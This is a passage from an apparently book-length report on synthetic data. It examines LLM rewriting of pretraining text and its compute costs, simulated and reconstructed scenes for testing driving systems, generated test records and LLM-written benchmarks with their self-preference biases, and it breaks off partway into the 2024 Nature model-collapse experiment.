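Using a larger model to rewrite web pages improves the training text, but only up to a point. Kang and colleagues repeated the rewriting with Llama 3 models of 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters and trained a 1-billion-parameter model on each result. The 8-billion generator produced better training text than the 3-billion one. The 70-billion generator was no better than the 8-billion one for questions and answers, and consistently worse for articles. These were short runs of 5 billion tokens with at most 20% synthetic text, so a small advantage for the largest generator could have gone unnoticed, though a large one probably would not have.

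Niklaus and colleagues found an even lower threshold, near 1 billion parameters rather than 8 billion. With Google's Gemma 3 models as generators, the score rose from 13.8 to 15.3 between 270 million and 1 billion parameters, then fell slightly, to 14.8 at 27 billion. The pattern was similar when the trained model had 6.2 billion parameters, six times as many as the 1-billion generator. One complicated prompt, in which the generator plans before it rewrites, needed a 4-billion generator. The two studies used different model families, prompts and measures, any of which could explain the difference in thresholds.

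These results make it unlikely that rewriting works mainly by distillation from a stronger model. The source page supplies most of the facts, and the generator only has to reorganise them without losing too many. Writing a textbook chapter is more demanding, and neither study tested whether a larger generator would write better textbooks.

### Did the models collapse?

Kang and colleagues call their evidence on model collapse mixed, defining collapse as higher loss on real text after a single round of training on synthetic data. Rewritten pages did not cause collapse at any scale they tested, and mixing them with real text worked better than using real text alone. These results count against a theory that even a 1% synthetic share can cause collapse. They consider the results for synthetic textbooks consistent with the theory because loss was higher, especially at small data budgets.

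The first half of this reading is more convincing than the second. A model trained only on textbooks would predict subtitles and court opinions badly even if people had written the textbooks, and the study didn't include human-written textbooks for comparison. Also, the mixture that was one-third textbooks overtook web text after about 20 billion tokens, which the theory doesn't predict.

Their long-range projections deserve less weight than either. They extend to 8 trillion tokens and 400 billion parameters, far beyond any model in the study. A combined fit over model size and data also predicts a lower final loss for training on textbooks alone than on web text, even though textbooks did clearly worse in the actual runs.

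The experiment does not test collapse as Xie and Hu define it, a decline in models over successive generations, because nobody used the trained models to rewrite the next batch of pages. Kang and colleagues list this among their limitations. Errors like the one about the intercooler would also barely change the loss. If a later generator rewrote that text, it could not recover the correct figure unless somebody had kept the shop's page.

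### The compute bill

Even a successful mixture saves compute only if the rewriting uses less compute than the training it replaces. A model needs about two arithmetic operations per parameter to process a token, whether it is reading or writing. Training needs about six, because it also involves calculating how to adjust every parameter.

Suppose a developer trains a model with 1 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, of which a 7-billion-parameter generator rewrote 33 billion:

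- training: 6 × 10⁹ × 10¹¹ = 6 × 10²⁰ operations
- writing: 2 × (7 × 10⁹) × (33 × 10⁹) ≈ 4.6 × 10²⁰
- reading the sources: about 4.6 × 10²⁰ again, if they are as long as the rewrites

Making the data thus takes about one and a half times as much compute as training on it. On one machine with eight A100 chips, Kang and colleagues could train a model of this size on about 15 billion tokens a day. The training would take almost a week, and the rewriting would take another ten days if it used the chips as efficiently. The rewriting would probably take longer, since a generator writes one token at a time, which uses the chips less efficiently.

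Web text alone costs nothing to rewrite, but if the mixture is five times as fast, reaching the same loss takes 500 billion tokens, or 33 days. The mixture takes 17 days in total, so it pays for itself even if the developer uses the rewrites only once. In general, it pays when the speed-up is greater than

1 + G × f × (1 + r) / (3 × N × k)

where G is the number of parameters in the generator, N the number in the trained model, f the share of rewritten text, r the length of a source divided by the length of its rewrite, and k the number of models trained on the result. With f = 0.33 and r = 1, this gives:

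| Generator | Trained model | Models trained on the data | Speed-up needed to break even |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 7 billion | 1 billion | 1 | 2.5 |
| 7 billion | 1 billion | 10 | 1.15 |
| 7 billion | 7 billion | 1 | 1.22 |
| 7 billion | 70 billion | 1 | 1.02 |
| 1 billion | 1 billion | 1 | 1.22 |

Reusing the rewrites helps because the developer only has to generate them once. Training a larger model helps because each token takes more compute to train on but no more to rewrite. Training for longer doesn't change the threshold if the developer keeps adding new rewrites in the same proportion.

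Source length can change whether rewriting saves compute. In *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026), the average source had 1,243 tokens and the average rewrite 708, which would raise the threshold in the first row from 2.5 to about 3.1. If every source had the 2,000 tokens that Kang and colleagues allowed, the threshold would be about 4.6, and a fivefold speed-up would barely make up for the compute used in rewriting. Making several rewrites of each page lowers the threshold, because software can store the result of reading the page and reuse it for each rewrite. At the average lengths in the megadocs paper, making eight rewrites from one reading takes less than half as much compute per rewrite as making only one.

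The speed-up is the least certain part of this calculation. Kang and colleagues found it for a 1-billion-parameter model at large data budgets, compared with training on unfiltered text. Compared with a well-filtered dataset, it could easily fall below 2.5, and the developer would then need to reuse the rewritten text, use a smaller generator or train a larger model to make a net saving. Larger models also seem to gain less from synthetic text, so training one may reduce the actual speed-up as well as the speed-up needed to break even.

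A developer who has run out of good pages has more reason to spend compute on rewriting, because the alternative is to train on the same pages repeatedly, which helps less with every pass. *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026) tests this case with a generator trained for the job. Preparing the generator and writing the text took 26.7% of all the compute for a 400-million-parameter model, and the share fell to 19.2% for a 1.1-billion-parameter model. Both models did better than ones trained on repeated text, and the larger one kept its lead after fine-tuning.

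Rewriting text costs far less than buying it. Assuming an A100 costs $2 an hour, the ten days of rewriting cost about $3,900, or 12 cents per million tokens. Even the $10 book licence costs over 600 times as much per token. But a book can contain facts that the web lacks, while a rewrite contains only what was in the source and whatever the generator adds, which may be wrong.

### From Phi to production models in 2026

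According to Kang and colleagues, Microsoft's Phi models, introduced in 2023, were the first production-grade models pretrained on textbook-style synthetic text. The developers of Phi-4, released in 2024, argue that such text improves reasoning, particularly in long training runs where more web text adds little. They also acknowledge that it can leave a model with less factual knowledge and make it more likely to invent facts.

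This is compatible with the poor results from textbooks at Meta. Kang and colleagues measured how well a model predicts many kinds of ordinary text, which reasoning exercises may do little to improve, and they did not test reasoning. They also had a 7-billion-parameter model write the textbooks starting from random web pages, so their results are weak evidence about textbooks that a stronger model writes on carefully chosen topics.

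Since then, rewriting has become common at very large scale. The chip maker Nvidia rewrote two trillion tokens for its Nemotron-CC dataset, and recent models from Microsoft, Nvidia and Alibaba each used hundreds of billions of synthetic tokens in pretraining, according to Niklaus and colleagues. Niklaus and colleagues used the lessons from their own experiments to create FinePhrase, an open dataset of 486 billion rewritten tokens. They generated it with a model of only 1.7 billion parameters. It outperformed the earlier synthetic datasets they tested and cost up to 30 times less to generate.

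The company DatologyAI generated over 8 trillion tokens for Trinity Large, according to the *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report*. About 6.5 trillion were rewritten web text, 1 trillion were in languages other than English and 0.8 trillion were code. Arcee drew the model's 17 trillion training tokens from a pool of 20 trillion. If all the rewritten web text went into that pool, it made up about a third, close to the best share in Kang and colleagues' much smaller experiments. At the 12 cents per million tokens assumed above, generating 6.5 trillion tokens would cost about $780,000. Licensing the same amount of text would take 50 million books and cost $500 million at $10 a book.

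A developer cannot measure how much rewriting contributed to a production model without also training the same model without the rewritten text, which is too expensive to do often. The companies with the strongest models also disclose less about their training data. According to Inquisitr, an Anthropic spokesperson said only that its Claude models train on public web data, commercially acquired datasets and data the company generates, without giving the share of each.

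## Simulated roads for training and testing driving systems

A language model that rewrites a web page can get a fact wrong without anyone noticing, but a program that draws a street already has a record of what is in the picture. To draw a car, it uses the car's 3D shape to work out which pixels to colour. If it also writes "car" at the same pixels of a second image, it labels every pixel exactly with almost no extra computation. Driving software needs these labels to learn where the road ends and the pavement begins, and people who label real photographs have to trace every outline by hand.

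In *Playing for Data*, Richter, Vineet and colleagues (2016) labelled images from the commercial game Grand Theft Auto V without access to its code. They placed a program between the game and the graphics card to record the drawing instructions. Each instruction combined a shape, a surface texture and a small program that calculated how the surface looked. The team then drew every scene again, with colours that encoded this combination at each pixel. This split the image into patches with exact edges, but a person still had to say what each patch was. One click labelled a patch and every other patch with the same combination, in all the images. The software also learned rules, such as that a certain shape always belonged to a car. In 98.7% of the images, the software had already labelled more than 90% of the area before a person got to them.

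The team labelled 24,966 game images in 49 hours, or about 7 seconds per image. Hand labelling took about 60 minutes per image for CamVid and 90 minutes for Cityscapes, two datasets of real streets. At those rates, labelling the game images would have taken at least 12 person-years. The 7 seconds exclude the time spent writing the software and about 30 seconds of computing per image.

### How many real images the game replaced

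Richter and colleagues tested the game images on CamVid, which has 367 training images and 233 test images. They scored each of 11 categories, such as road or pedestrian, by dividing the number of pixels that both the model and the human labelers assigned to it by the number that either assigned to it. The final score is the average over the categories, and a perfect score is 100.

| Training images | Score on real test images |
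| --- | --- |
| Game images only | 43.6 |
| All real images, no game images | 65.0 |
| A quarter of the real images, plus game images | 63.9 |
| A third of the real images, plus game images | 65.2 |
| Half of the real images, plus game images | 66.5 |
| All real images, plus game images | 68.9 |

With the game images added, a third of the real images were enough to match the full real set. The game images took 49 hours to label, while the roughly 245 real images they replaced would have taken 245 hours at an hour each. That saving is worthwhile even though it took about 100 game images to replace each real one. Fewer game images might have been enough, but the team never tested fewer. The comparison also lacks a model trained on a third of the real images alone, so it is unclear how much of the 65.2 score came from the game images.

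The effect of adding game images also varied widely between categories. On KITTI, another street dataset, which had only 100 real training images, adding game images raised the average score from 59.0 to 61.6. Almost all of this gain came from pedestrians, whose score rose from 1.0 to 29.7, probably because the real images showed too few pedestrians to learn from and the game images supplied more. Gains and losses in the other ten categories roughly cancelled out. The score for cyclists fell from 27.9 to 22.6, but with 46 test images, this could be chance.

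### Narrowing the gap between simulation and reality

The model trained only on game images scored 21 points lower than the one trained on real images, although it had 68 times as many examples. Developers call this the gap between simulation and reality. Part of it arises because a game's light, surfaces and camera differ from real ones. The buildings, signs and cars also differ, because the game is set in a fictional Los Angeles and CamVid shows Cambridge in England. If the software also has to predict what other people will do, simulated drivers and pedestrians who behave unrealistically are another source of error.

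One way to narrow the gap is domain randomization, which varies the scenes at random. For each image, a program picks new values for details such as car colour, sun angle and camera height. A model can't rely on details that keep changing, so it has to learn from what stays the same, such as a car's shape. If the range is wide enough, a real street looks like one more variation. The method needs no real images, but it covers only what somebody thought to vary. If every simulated pedestrian walks upright, changing their clothes will not teach the model to recognise a person in a wheelchair.

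Adding real images to the training data corrects unidentified differences between simulated and real images. Richter and colleagues put four real and four game images in every training batch, so the model trained on both equally often despite the shortage of real ones. They then trained it for another 4,000 steps on real images alone. Adding real images can be combined with random variation, and even a few real images are useful for checking whether the variation has helped.

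### Why road miles are a slow test

Simulation is harder to avoid in testing than in training, because the crashes that matter most are rare. Human drivers in the US have roughly one fatal crash per 100 million miles. Waymo (2026), Alphabet's driverless taxi company, reports nearly 200 million autonomous miles. Human drivers would have about two fatal crashes over that distance, and a fleet only as safe as they are would still have about a one-in-seven chance of having none.

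Measuring an improvement takes far longer. If the software is 20% safer than human drivers, it will have about 80 fatal crashes in 10 billion miles, compared with their 100. The random error on 80 crashes is about ±18, so the difference of 20 would barely exceed it. *Waymo Simulated Driving Behavior in Reconstructed Fatal Crashes* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, 2021) also cites an estimate of over 10 billion miles. By the time a fleet had driven that far, its developers would have changed the software many times, and the early miles would be weak evidence of how safe the current version is.

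### A simulated test, step by step

In simulation, developers can put the software directly into rare situations. Scanlon and colleagues at Waymo did this with real fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, where the company was running its taxis.

1. **Build the scenario.** Developers can reconstruct a crash, replay a recorded drive or have a program generate a situation. The Waymo team requested records of all 107 fatal crashes in Chandler from 2008 to 2017. Outside engineers worked out how fast each vehicle was going and where. They did not know who the client was or what the reconstructions were for.
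2. **Replace a driver.** The driving software took over one vehicle at a time. After the team excluded crashes with missing records, motorcycles and lorries, and roads that Waymo had not mapped or with limits above 45 mph, 72 crashes remained. They gave 91 drivers to replace.
3. **Line up the vehicles.** The software keeps to the speed limit, so in place of a speeding driver it might reach the junction late and miss the crash by luck. The team set its starting point so that the vehicles would still collide if neither reacted, and far enough back that its sensors could not yet detect the other vehicle.
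4. **Run the software.** It received simulated sensor data with realistic range and delay, then steered and braked as it would on the road. The other vehicle took no evasive action, which made the test harder. In some simulators the surrounding traffic does react, which is more realistic but adds another model that can be wrong.
5. **Vary the scenario.** The team ran each case five times and kept the worst result. When nobody knew exactly when a traffic light had turned amber, they tried the possible times in half-second steps.
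6. **Score the outcome.** A program calculated the force and direction of any impact and estimated the risk of serious injury from past crash data.

Scanlon and colleagues call the person whose unexpected action led to the crash the initiator, and the other driver the responder.

| Driver replaced | Simulations | Crash avoided | Less severe | Unchanged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Initiator | 52 | 52 | 0 | 0 |
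| Responder | 39 | 32 | 4 | 3 |

In all three unchanged crashes, another vehicle hit the car from behind. In the four less severe ones, someone turned left across its path. The estimated risk of serious injury fell from 48% to 37% in one of these four and from 11% to 0.7% in another. As responder, the software avoided 32 crashes, 20 of them without hard braking or swerving.

The perfect result for initiators is less impressive than it looks. These drivers had run red lights, drifted out of their lanes or turned without enough room, and software that follows the rules and never gets tired will not repeat those mistakes. It may make different ones, such as misreading an unusual object, that a collection of human crashes does not include. Scanlon and colleagues acknowledge this and say that Waymo uses other methods to look for its own system's failures.

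The responder result is better evidence of the software's skill, but it is based on only 39 cases. If they were a random sample of similar crashes, the true share avoided could be anywhere from about 67% to 91%. The comparison also favours the software because it includes only human drivers who crashed, not those who avoided a crash in the same situation. An attentive person might have avoided many of these crashes too.

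The simulation adds uncertainty. The team used one reconstruction per crash, mostly without the surrounding traffic, and simulated average rather than poor sensor performance. The software avoided some crashes by small margins, so a slightly different speed or position could have changed the outcome. Varying these details over many runs would have shown how often that happened. Waymo was also testing its own product, and Claims Journal's *Alphabet’s Waymo Says Its Tech Would Avoid Fatal Human Crashes* (2021) pointed out that the study was not independent. Still, the study tested the software on more fatal situations than the software would encounter in billions of miles of driving.

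### A simulator learned from video

Reconstructed crashes can only test driving systems in situations that have already happened. In February 2026 Waymo announced the Waymo World Model, a generative model that produces the scenes itself. Waymo adapted it from Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model trained on a large collection of videos, and trained it further to produce lidar data as well as camera images. Lidar measures distance with laser pulses, and ordinary videos do not contain this data.

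Engineers can control a scene in three ways. They can change how the car drives, for example to see what would have happened if it had not yielded. They can move other road users or alter the road layout and traffic lights. They can also describe in words the conditions they want, such as snow or a different time of day. Waymo's examples include a tornado, a flooded cul-de-sac and an elephant on the road. The model can also turn an ordinary dashcam video into a simulation of what a Waymo car would have sensed in the same place.

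Waymo's learned model overcomes a weakness of simulators that rebuild a scene from recordings. If the simulated car strays too far from the recorded route, those simulators have no data for what it should see, and the picture breaks down. A learned model fills the gap with something plausible, but not necessarily accurate. This matters most for the lidar data, because Waymo presumably has few real recordings of rare scenes, such as an elephant on the road, to compare it with. The Decoder's *Waymo taps Google Deepmind's Genie 3 to simulate driving scenarios* noted that the announcement contained no benchmark results or independent evaluations. The announcement shows that Waymo can generate a wide range of scenes, but doesn't establish that software that can handle them could also handle real ones.

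### What regulators require of a simulator

Regulators accept simulation as part of the evidence that a vehicle is safe, provided that the manufacturer can show that the simulator is reliable for the purpose. The EU has had detailed rules since 2022, in an annex to Implementing Regulation 2022/1426, which is available on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database. A manufacturer that wants approval for a fully automated vehicle must, among other things:

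- compare the simulator with real measurements, such as how often a sensor detects an object or when the vehicle starts to brake, in scenarios that cover as much as possible of the conditions it will be used for
- find out which inputs affect the results most, estimate how uncertain the results are and add safety margins to match
- state how much the results vary if the simulator uses random numbers, and be able to repeat any run exactly
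- store every version of the simulator used for certification and be able to trace each result to its version
- document all this in a "simulation handbook".

The authority assesses the documents and may carry out physical tests to check the simulator. This assessment determines the conditions in which the manufacturer may rely on the simulator, so one that reproduces dry roads well does not automatically count as evidence for icy ones. The annex sets no general figure for how closely simulation and reality must agree. The manufacturer chooses the tolerance and has to justify it, so the strictness of the check depends largely on how critically the authority examines that justification. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) added rules for automated valet parking but left these requirements unchanged.

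Similar rules are on the way elsewhere. In June 2026, a UN forum on vehicle standards approved the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving. Manufacturers will have to provide evidence from simulation, test tracks and real roads, and their virtual tools will have to meet strict credibility criteria, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). Under the March draft of one of the two texts, authorities could also demand demonstrations, audits or more tests if the evidence did not convince them, according to the law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). The other text, UN Regulation No. 185, is not yet in force. Countries have six months to object under a treaty notice dated 30 July (United Nations, 2026), and the regulation fails only if more than a fifth of them do. In the United States, the road safety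 regulator NHTSA is updating its voluntary guidance and taking comments until July 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules.

A learned simulator could easily meet some of the EU requirements. For instance, storing the model and its random seed should make a run repeatable. Proving the simulator's accuracy against real measurements is harder, especially for the rare scenes where it is most useful. A manufacturer can check simulated lidar against recordings from ordinary streets, but probably has none from inside a tornado.

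### When a simulator can take part in collapse

A hand-built simulator cannot cause model collapse by itself, because training a driving model on its images doesn't change the simulator. If the simulator contains no wheelchairs, every driving model trained on its scenes will lack practice with wheelchairs, but the gap will not widen from one model to the next.

The gap between simulated and real driving can widen if developers train each version of a learned simulator on the output of the previous one. Suppose an animal appears in one of every 10,000 real drives, and each version of the simulator halves that rate. By the fifth version, an animal would appear in only one of every 320,000 drives. Driving software tested on these scenes would seem to be getting safer because the tests would include fewer difficult cases. Test questions written by a language model can become too easy in a similar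 way.

This can happen by accident if the web video used for training includes generated clips, or if simulated drives are stored in the same archive as recorded ones. A company with its own fleet can reduce the risk by marking generated footage and training every version on the original recordings. New recordings also help because the other road users and the sensor readings are real, although the current software influences what they contain, since a cautious car gets into fewer near misses. Research on repeated training has focused on text and image generators, so it is unclear how quickly a driving simulator would deteriorate.

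A learned simulator's output can also get worse within a single run, as small errors in one moment carry over into the next. Waymo acknowledges that quality is harder to keep stable in longer simulations, and offers a more efficient version of its model for them. This differs from model collapse because the model doesn't change and the next run starts afresh. It could contribute to collapse if someone trained the next simulator on the degraded footage.

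## Generated test questions and records for measuring a model

A driving simulator can repeat a rare danger as often as its developers like. Developers of medical, financial and language models also need rare cases, but they seldom have known rules to build a simulator from, so they have to fit a generator to real records or ask a language model to write the test.

Suppose a model diagnoses 80% of patients correctly. If p is the measured accuracy and n the number of people in the test, the 95% margin of error is

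±1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

The margin of error is 1.1 percentage points for a group of 5,000 people and 11 points for a group of 50. A score of 80% on the 50 people is therefore consistent with a true accuracy anywhere from 69% to 91%, which is too wide a range to show whether the model works as well for them as for everyone else. Reducing the margin to a tenth requires a hundred times as many people. If the group makes up 1% of patients, a developer would have to collect about 500,000 records at random to get 5,000 from the group.

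### Inventing more people from a small group

One response is to generate more test records for the small group. Van Breugel, Imrie and colleagues (2023), in *Can You Rely on Your Model Evaluation?*, fitted a generator to all the real test records, including those from larger groups. They then used it to produce the extra records and measured the model's accuracy on them. The generator also produces an outcome for each invented person, such as whether they earn over $50,000, which serves as the correct answer when the model is scored.

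Synthetic records can measure a model's performance on a small group more accurately than the real records can, because the generator also learns from larger groups. If income rises with education and working hours across the whole population, the generator can apply that pattern to a group with only 20 members. But the pattern is wrong if the small group differs from the rest, and testers often want to find out whether it does.

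In one experiment, the team used about 2,100 real income records for testing and held back 19,600 others to find the model's true accuracy for each racial group. For two groups that each made up 1% of the records, or about 21 people, the accuracy estimated from generated records was within about one point of the true figure. An estimate from 21 real people would typically be off by about five points, if the model is right nine times out of ten. For a group that made up 9%, however, the estimate from generated records was off by 17.6 points, and the error hardly changed between repetitions. An estimate from that group's roughly 190 real records would typically have been off by three points at most. Estimates from two other kinds of generator were off by at least 16 points for every group.

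For groups defined by two features, such as young women, the average error was 11.9 points with generated records and 20.3 with real ones. This comparison is hard to interpret because something other than chance must explain most of the error with real records. The comparison left out groups with fewer than 100 people, and for groups that large, chance alone should produce an average error of at most about four points.

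Van Breugel and colleagues also tried to predict how models trained on American prostate cancer patients would perform on British patients. They took a few features, such as age, from the British records and had a generator trained on American patients fill in the rest. The estimated accuracy was off by 2.3 points on average, compared with 25.8 points for a test on the unaltered American records. The method also ranked the models correctly. It assumes that patients who match on the chosen features are otherwise alike in both countries. That assumption failed with only one feature, and the estimates improved as the team added more.

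### What extra samples cannot add

Generating 5,000 patients from 50 real ones shrinks the calculated margin of error to about one point, but that margin applies only to the model's performance on the generator's version of the group. Suppose 2% of the group have an implant that always causes the model to make an error, and nobody outside the group has one. There is a 36% chance that none of the 50 real patients has the implant. In that case the generator has no example of it to learn from, and none of the invented patients will have it, however many are generated.

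Training several generators and comparing their estimates gives some warning that an estimate is unreliable. When van Breugel and colleagues cut groups to fewer than 10 real records, the intervals were 10 to 20 points wide, and they advise collecting more data in such cases. But the generators are all trained on the same records, so their estimates can agree even if every generator misses the implant.

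The problem is worse if the same generator also made the training data. *Synthetic data, real errors* (2023) notes that a test drawn from that generator gives a biased estimate of performance on real data. When no real records are available, it recommends testing on data from separately trained generators, which reduces the bias. If one generator made both the training and test sets after losing its rare cases through model collapse, both sets will lack those cases and the score can stay high, as with the driving simulator that showed fewer and fewer animals.

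### Many machine grades and a few human ones

If real inputs are plentiful and only the grading is expensive, it is safer to have a machine grade many real items and people grade a small random sample, then use the sample to correct the machine's average error. *AutoEval Done Right* (Boyeau, Angelopoulos and colleagues, 2024) does this with prediction-powered inference.

They measured the benefit as effective sample size, the number of human-graded items that would give the same precision without the machine:

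| What they tested | Source of the machine grades | Gain in effective sample size |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Image classifiers | Each classifier's own confidence | about 50% |
| Models that predict the effects of protein mutations | Another protein model | about 50% |
| Chatbots | GPT-4o mini, choosing the better of two answers | 20% to 25% |

A 50% gain makes 1,000 human grades as useful as 1,500. For the group of 50 people, the margin would shrink from about 11 points to 9 if the tester also had many ungraded real people from the same group. The saving is modest because the machine grades were only loosely related to the human ones. The rule of thumb from the labelling studies implies an R² of about a third for a 50% gain, and a fifth or less for the chatbot result.

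In return, the estimate does not inherit the machine's bias, even though the image classifiers in effect graded their own output. But both sets of items must represent the inputs the model will receive in use, and generated inputs may not. A person grading the answers to generated questions can tell whether the answers are right, but not whether real users would ask those questions.

### Tests written by language models

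Language models have written test questions since at least 2022. In AdaTest, published that year, GPT-3 drafted tests and people refined them. Researchers at Anthropic also had language models write 154 sets of questions to test how models behave, and crowd workers agreed with 90% to 100% of the labels.

By 2025, one model could both write a test and grade it. In *Zero-shot Benchmarking*, Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet a template with blanks for topic, difficulty, style, length and type of user. The blanks could be filled in 9.8 million ways, which kept the questions from repeating. The model wrote 500 questions for each task, then scored other models' answers on a six-point scale. The English test set cost about $5, compared with $500 for a set of 500 questions selected from real users' chats and over $100,000 for the science test GPQA.

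The 2026 systems leave more of the design to the model. In *AutoSciBench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.6 Sol develops a science test in several stages, starting with the concept. The two models also judged the results, and both gave the generated tests higher average marks than tests assembled by people. Their agreement makes it less likely that one judge's bias explains the result, but both may favor machine-written text. *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026) found such a preference in stories. Human readers saw little difference in quality between stories by people and by models, but a model judge gave every machine-written story full marks on several measures, including originality.

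### How people checked the questions

*What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?* (Gill, Ravichander and Marasović, 2025) reports the most thorough human check. The researchers had GPT-4 Turbo write new versions of two reading tests made by crowd workers. CondaQA tests what negated statements imply, and DROP requires counting and arithmetic. The crowd workers' instructions worked badly as prompts, so the researchers wrote new ones, generated eight questions per passage and filtered them with further model calls. One of them then checked whether the questions followed the original guidelines, and found that 72.8% of the CondaQA questions and 88.7% of the DROP questions did. The final DROP prompt had scored 100% on a smaller trial of 16, so checking only a few items can be misleading.

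Sixteen language researchers then compared generated items with the originals without knowing which was which. They often preferred the generated ones. For CondaQA, they accepted 64.5% of the generated questions and 58.1% of the human-written ones. The team thinks this is because the generated items were simpler and followed the guidelines more literally.

To get reliable answers, the team paid 59 crowd workers $1,744 for 1,242 answers, three per question, and kept the questions on which at least two workers agreed. That comes to about $4.20 for each question checked, and more for each one kept. Pombal's questions cost about one cent each to write, so checking them this way would raise the cost several hundredfold, though they would still be far cheaper than GPQA's.

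Other generated tests have had lighter checks. In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026), one person rated 50 tasks for conversational agents. These ratings correlated with those of three model judges at 0.32 to 0.67, where 0 means no relation and 1 means the same order. *BenchBench* (Zheng, Luo and colleagues, 2026) found that test sets with more invalid questions were worse at separating strong models from weak ones, so skipping the check is risky. It also found only a moderate correlation, about 0.37, between how well a model answers questions and how well it designs tests, so the top model on a leaderboard may not be the best at writing the next test.

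### Does a model do better on its own test?

A model that writes a test may choose subjects it does well on and phrase questions in its own style. It may also put its own mistakes into the answer key. If the key wrongly says that a river flows north, the model will later earn a mark for repeating that mistake, while a model that answers correctly will lose one.

*Silencer* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) measured this with seven models. The researchers divided each model's score by the average score of a group of reference models, both on a test the model had written and on a human-made test. In maths, the ratio was about 0.10 higher on the model's own test, so a model that scored 5% above the reference average on the human-made test would score about 15% above it on its own. In language understanding, the difference was about 0.06.

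They then changed one part of the human-made test at a time. A model's relative score in maths rose by 0.02 when it only rephrased the questions, by 0.025 when it chose the questions but not the answers, and by 0.09 when it supplied the answer key for human questions. Mistakes shared by the answer key and the model's answers thus raise the score much more than style does, at least for questions with one right answer.

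A translation has no single right answer, so the grader's preferences can also affect its score. Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, had Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 write texts in four languages with little online text, including Bemba and Aymara. All three models translated each text into English, and the model that wrote the text graded the translations. Each model ranked itself first, though at most one could have been the best translator.

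Claude ranked about half a place higher when it wrote and graded the translation test than when the other two models did. Gemini and GPT-4.1 ranked 0.26 and 0.29 places higher on their own tests. When a separate scoring program did the grading, the advantage shrank to between 0.09 and 0.24 places, so both the writing and the grading contributed. Poor writing was part of the cause, because over a fifth of Gemini's texts were full of repeated phrases, and a model translates its own repetitive text better than other models do.

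Xu and colleagues found little or no such bias when the models wrote in English. Their results on chatbot questions support this for Gemini and Claude, but GPT-4.1 still ranked itself about 0.2 places too high in English, nearly the same as in Bemba. The measure is also imperfect because it relies on the other two models' opinions. *Play Favorites* (2025) warns that a judge that gives its own answers high marks may have written better answers, and that only an independent measure of quality, such as human scores, can show whether it did.

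Combining tests written by several models removes most of the measured bias. Yuan and colleagues had models rephrase each other's questions, compare answers and pool their tests, giving less weight to tests that disagreed with the pool. On average, self-bias fell from 0.113 to 0.009, and the correlation with scores on human-made tests rose from 0.655 to 0.833. The method used about 30% more computing. In maths, simple pooling accounted for most of the improvement. But pooling can't remove mistakes that all the models share, like those of Kohli's nine-model panel. Even after the models had compared answers, another model judged about 11% of the answer key to be wrong.

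### Do generated tests rank models as human-made ones do?

Pombal and colleagues checked, for every pair of models, whether their generated test favored the same model as human judges did. The two agreed on 84% to 86% of pairs in general chat, depending on the language, and on 79% in translation, where chance would give 50% in either case. The usual method of averaging standard tests reached 76% to 83% in chat. Questions from real users, with the same model grading the answers, did better than the generated ones in three of the four languages, reaching 90% to 92%. The choice of grader mattered at least as much as the choice of model that wrote the questions. Using a small open model to grade answers to Claude's questions lowered agreement in English from 85% to 70%, whereas with Claude as the grader, questions from even the smallest open model still gave 77%.

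Gill and colleagues compared the generated and original versions of their two reading tests directly. The scores are out of 100:

| Model | CondaQA, original | CondaQA, generated | DROP, original | DROP, generated |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 81.0 | 81.4 | 50.5 | 74.6 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 76.7 | 79.7 | 59.3 | 81.8 |
| o3-mini | 72.4 | 83.1 | 74.3 | 90.9 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 70.7 | 76.3 | 57.9 | 75.8 |
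| GPT-4o | 69.8 | 84.1 | 61.7 | 84.8 |

On DROP, the five models rank in the same order on both versions, although every score is 17 to 24 points higher on the generated one. On CondaQA, GPT-4o moves from last place to first, and only four of the ten pairs of models keep the same order. Chance may explain some of the swaps, since several models are within a few points of each other. GPT-4 Turbo wrote the questions but gained only three points on its own CondaQA test, so self-preference is not the main reason for the swaps. The generated questions were mostly easier, and when most models do well, the differences between them shrink.

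Generated tests are most reliable when the models being compared differ a lot, and least useful for choosing between two nearly equal models. In the translation study, the three leading models gave similar rankings of three weaker open models, apart from one bias of GPT-4.1's, but disagreed on how to rank one another. Human-made tests are imperfect references too, because their questions can leak into training data, whereas a newly generated test starts out unseen. Yuan and colleagues traced some models' relatively low scores on generated tests to such leaks, which had inflated those models' scores on the original tests.

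A test can rank models correctly and still give them the wrong scores, so *EvalBuilder* (2026), a study of whether language models can build efficient tests, checks rankings and scores separately. The same problem can arise when a model grades the answers. In *The LALA Benchmark* (2026), a test of literary and linguistic analysis, people and GPT-5.6 Sol ranked 17 models almost identically, with no model moving more than two places. But the average score was 39.7% from people and 33.4% from Sol. They graded different sets of answers, which may account for part of the gap. A shift like this matters little when choosing between models, but it can change whether a model reaches the minimum score required for release.

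## The 2024 Nature experiment on training models on their own text

In most of the cases so far, a generator made data once, and nobody trained the next generator on it. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues repeated the cycle of generating data and training on it in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, published in *Nature* in July 2024. They fine-tuned a small language model on Wikipedia articles, had it write a synthetic version of them, fine-tuned the next model on that version, and continued for nine rounds. The experiment became the best-known evidence of model collapse, although several of its features probably made the damage worse than it would be in ordinary training.

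### Nine rounds of Wikipedia articles

The team used OPT-125m, a model from Meta with 125 million parameters, about a tenth as many as most of the models in the studies of rewritten web pages. A round went as follows:

1. Fine-tune the model on the current dataset, which at the start was wikitext2, a collection of real Wikipedia articles.
2. Split the original articles into blocks of 64 tokens.
3. Give the model each block and have it write the next 64 tokens.
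4. Join these continuations into a dataset as large as the original, and use it for the next round.

A model that made no errors would have reproduced the original articles. The team generated the continuations with five-way beam search, which extends several candidate texts token by token, keeps the five most probable at each step, and returns the best one at the end. The result is close to the most probable continuation. Plain sampling instead draws each token at random according to its probability, so it sometimes picks less likely words.

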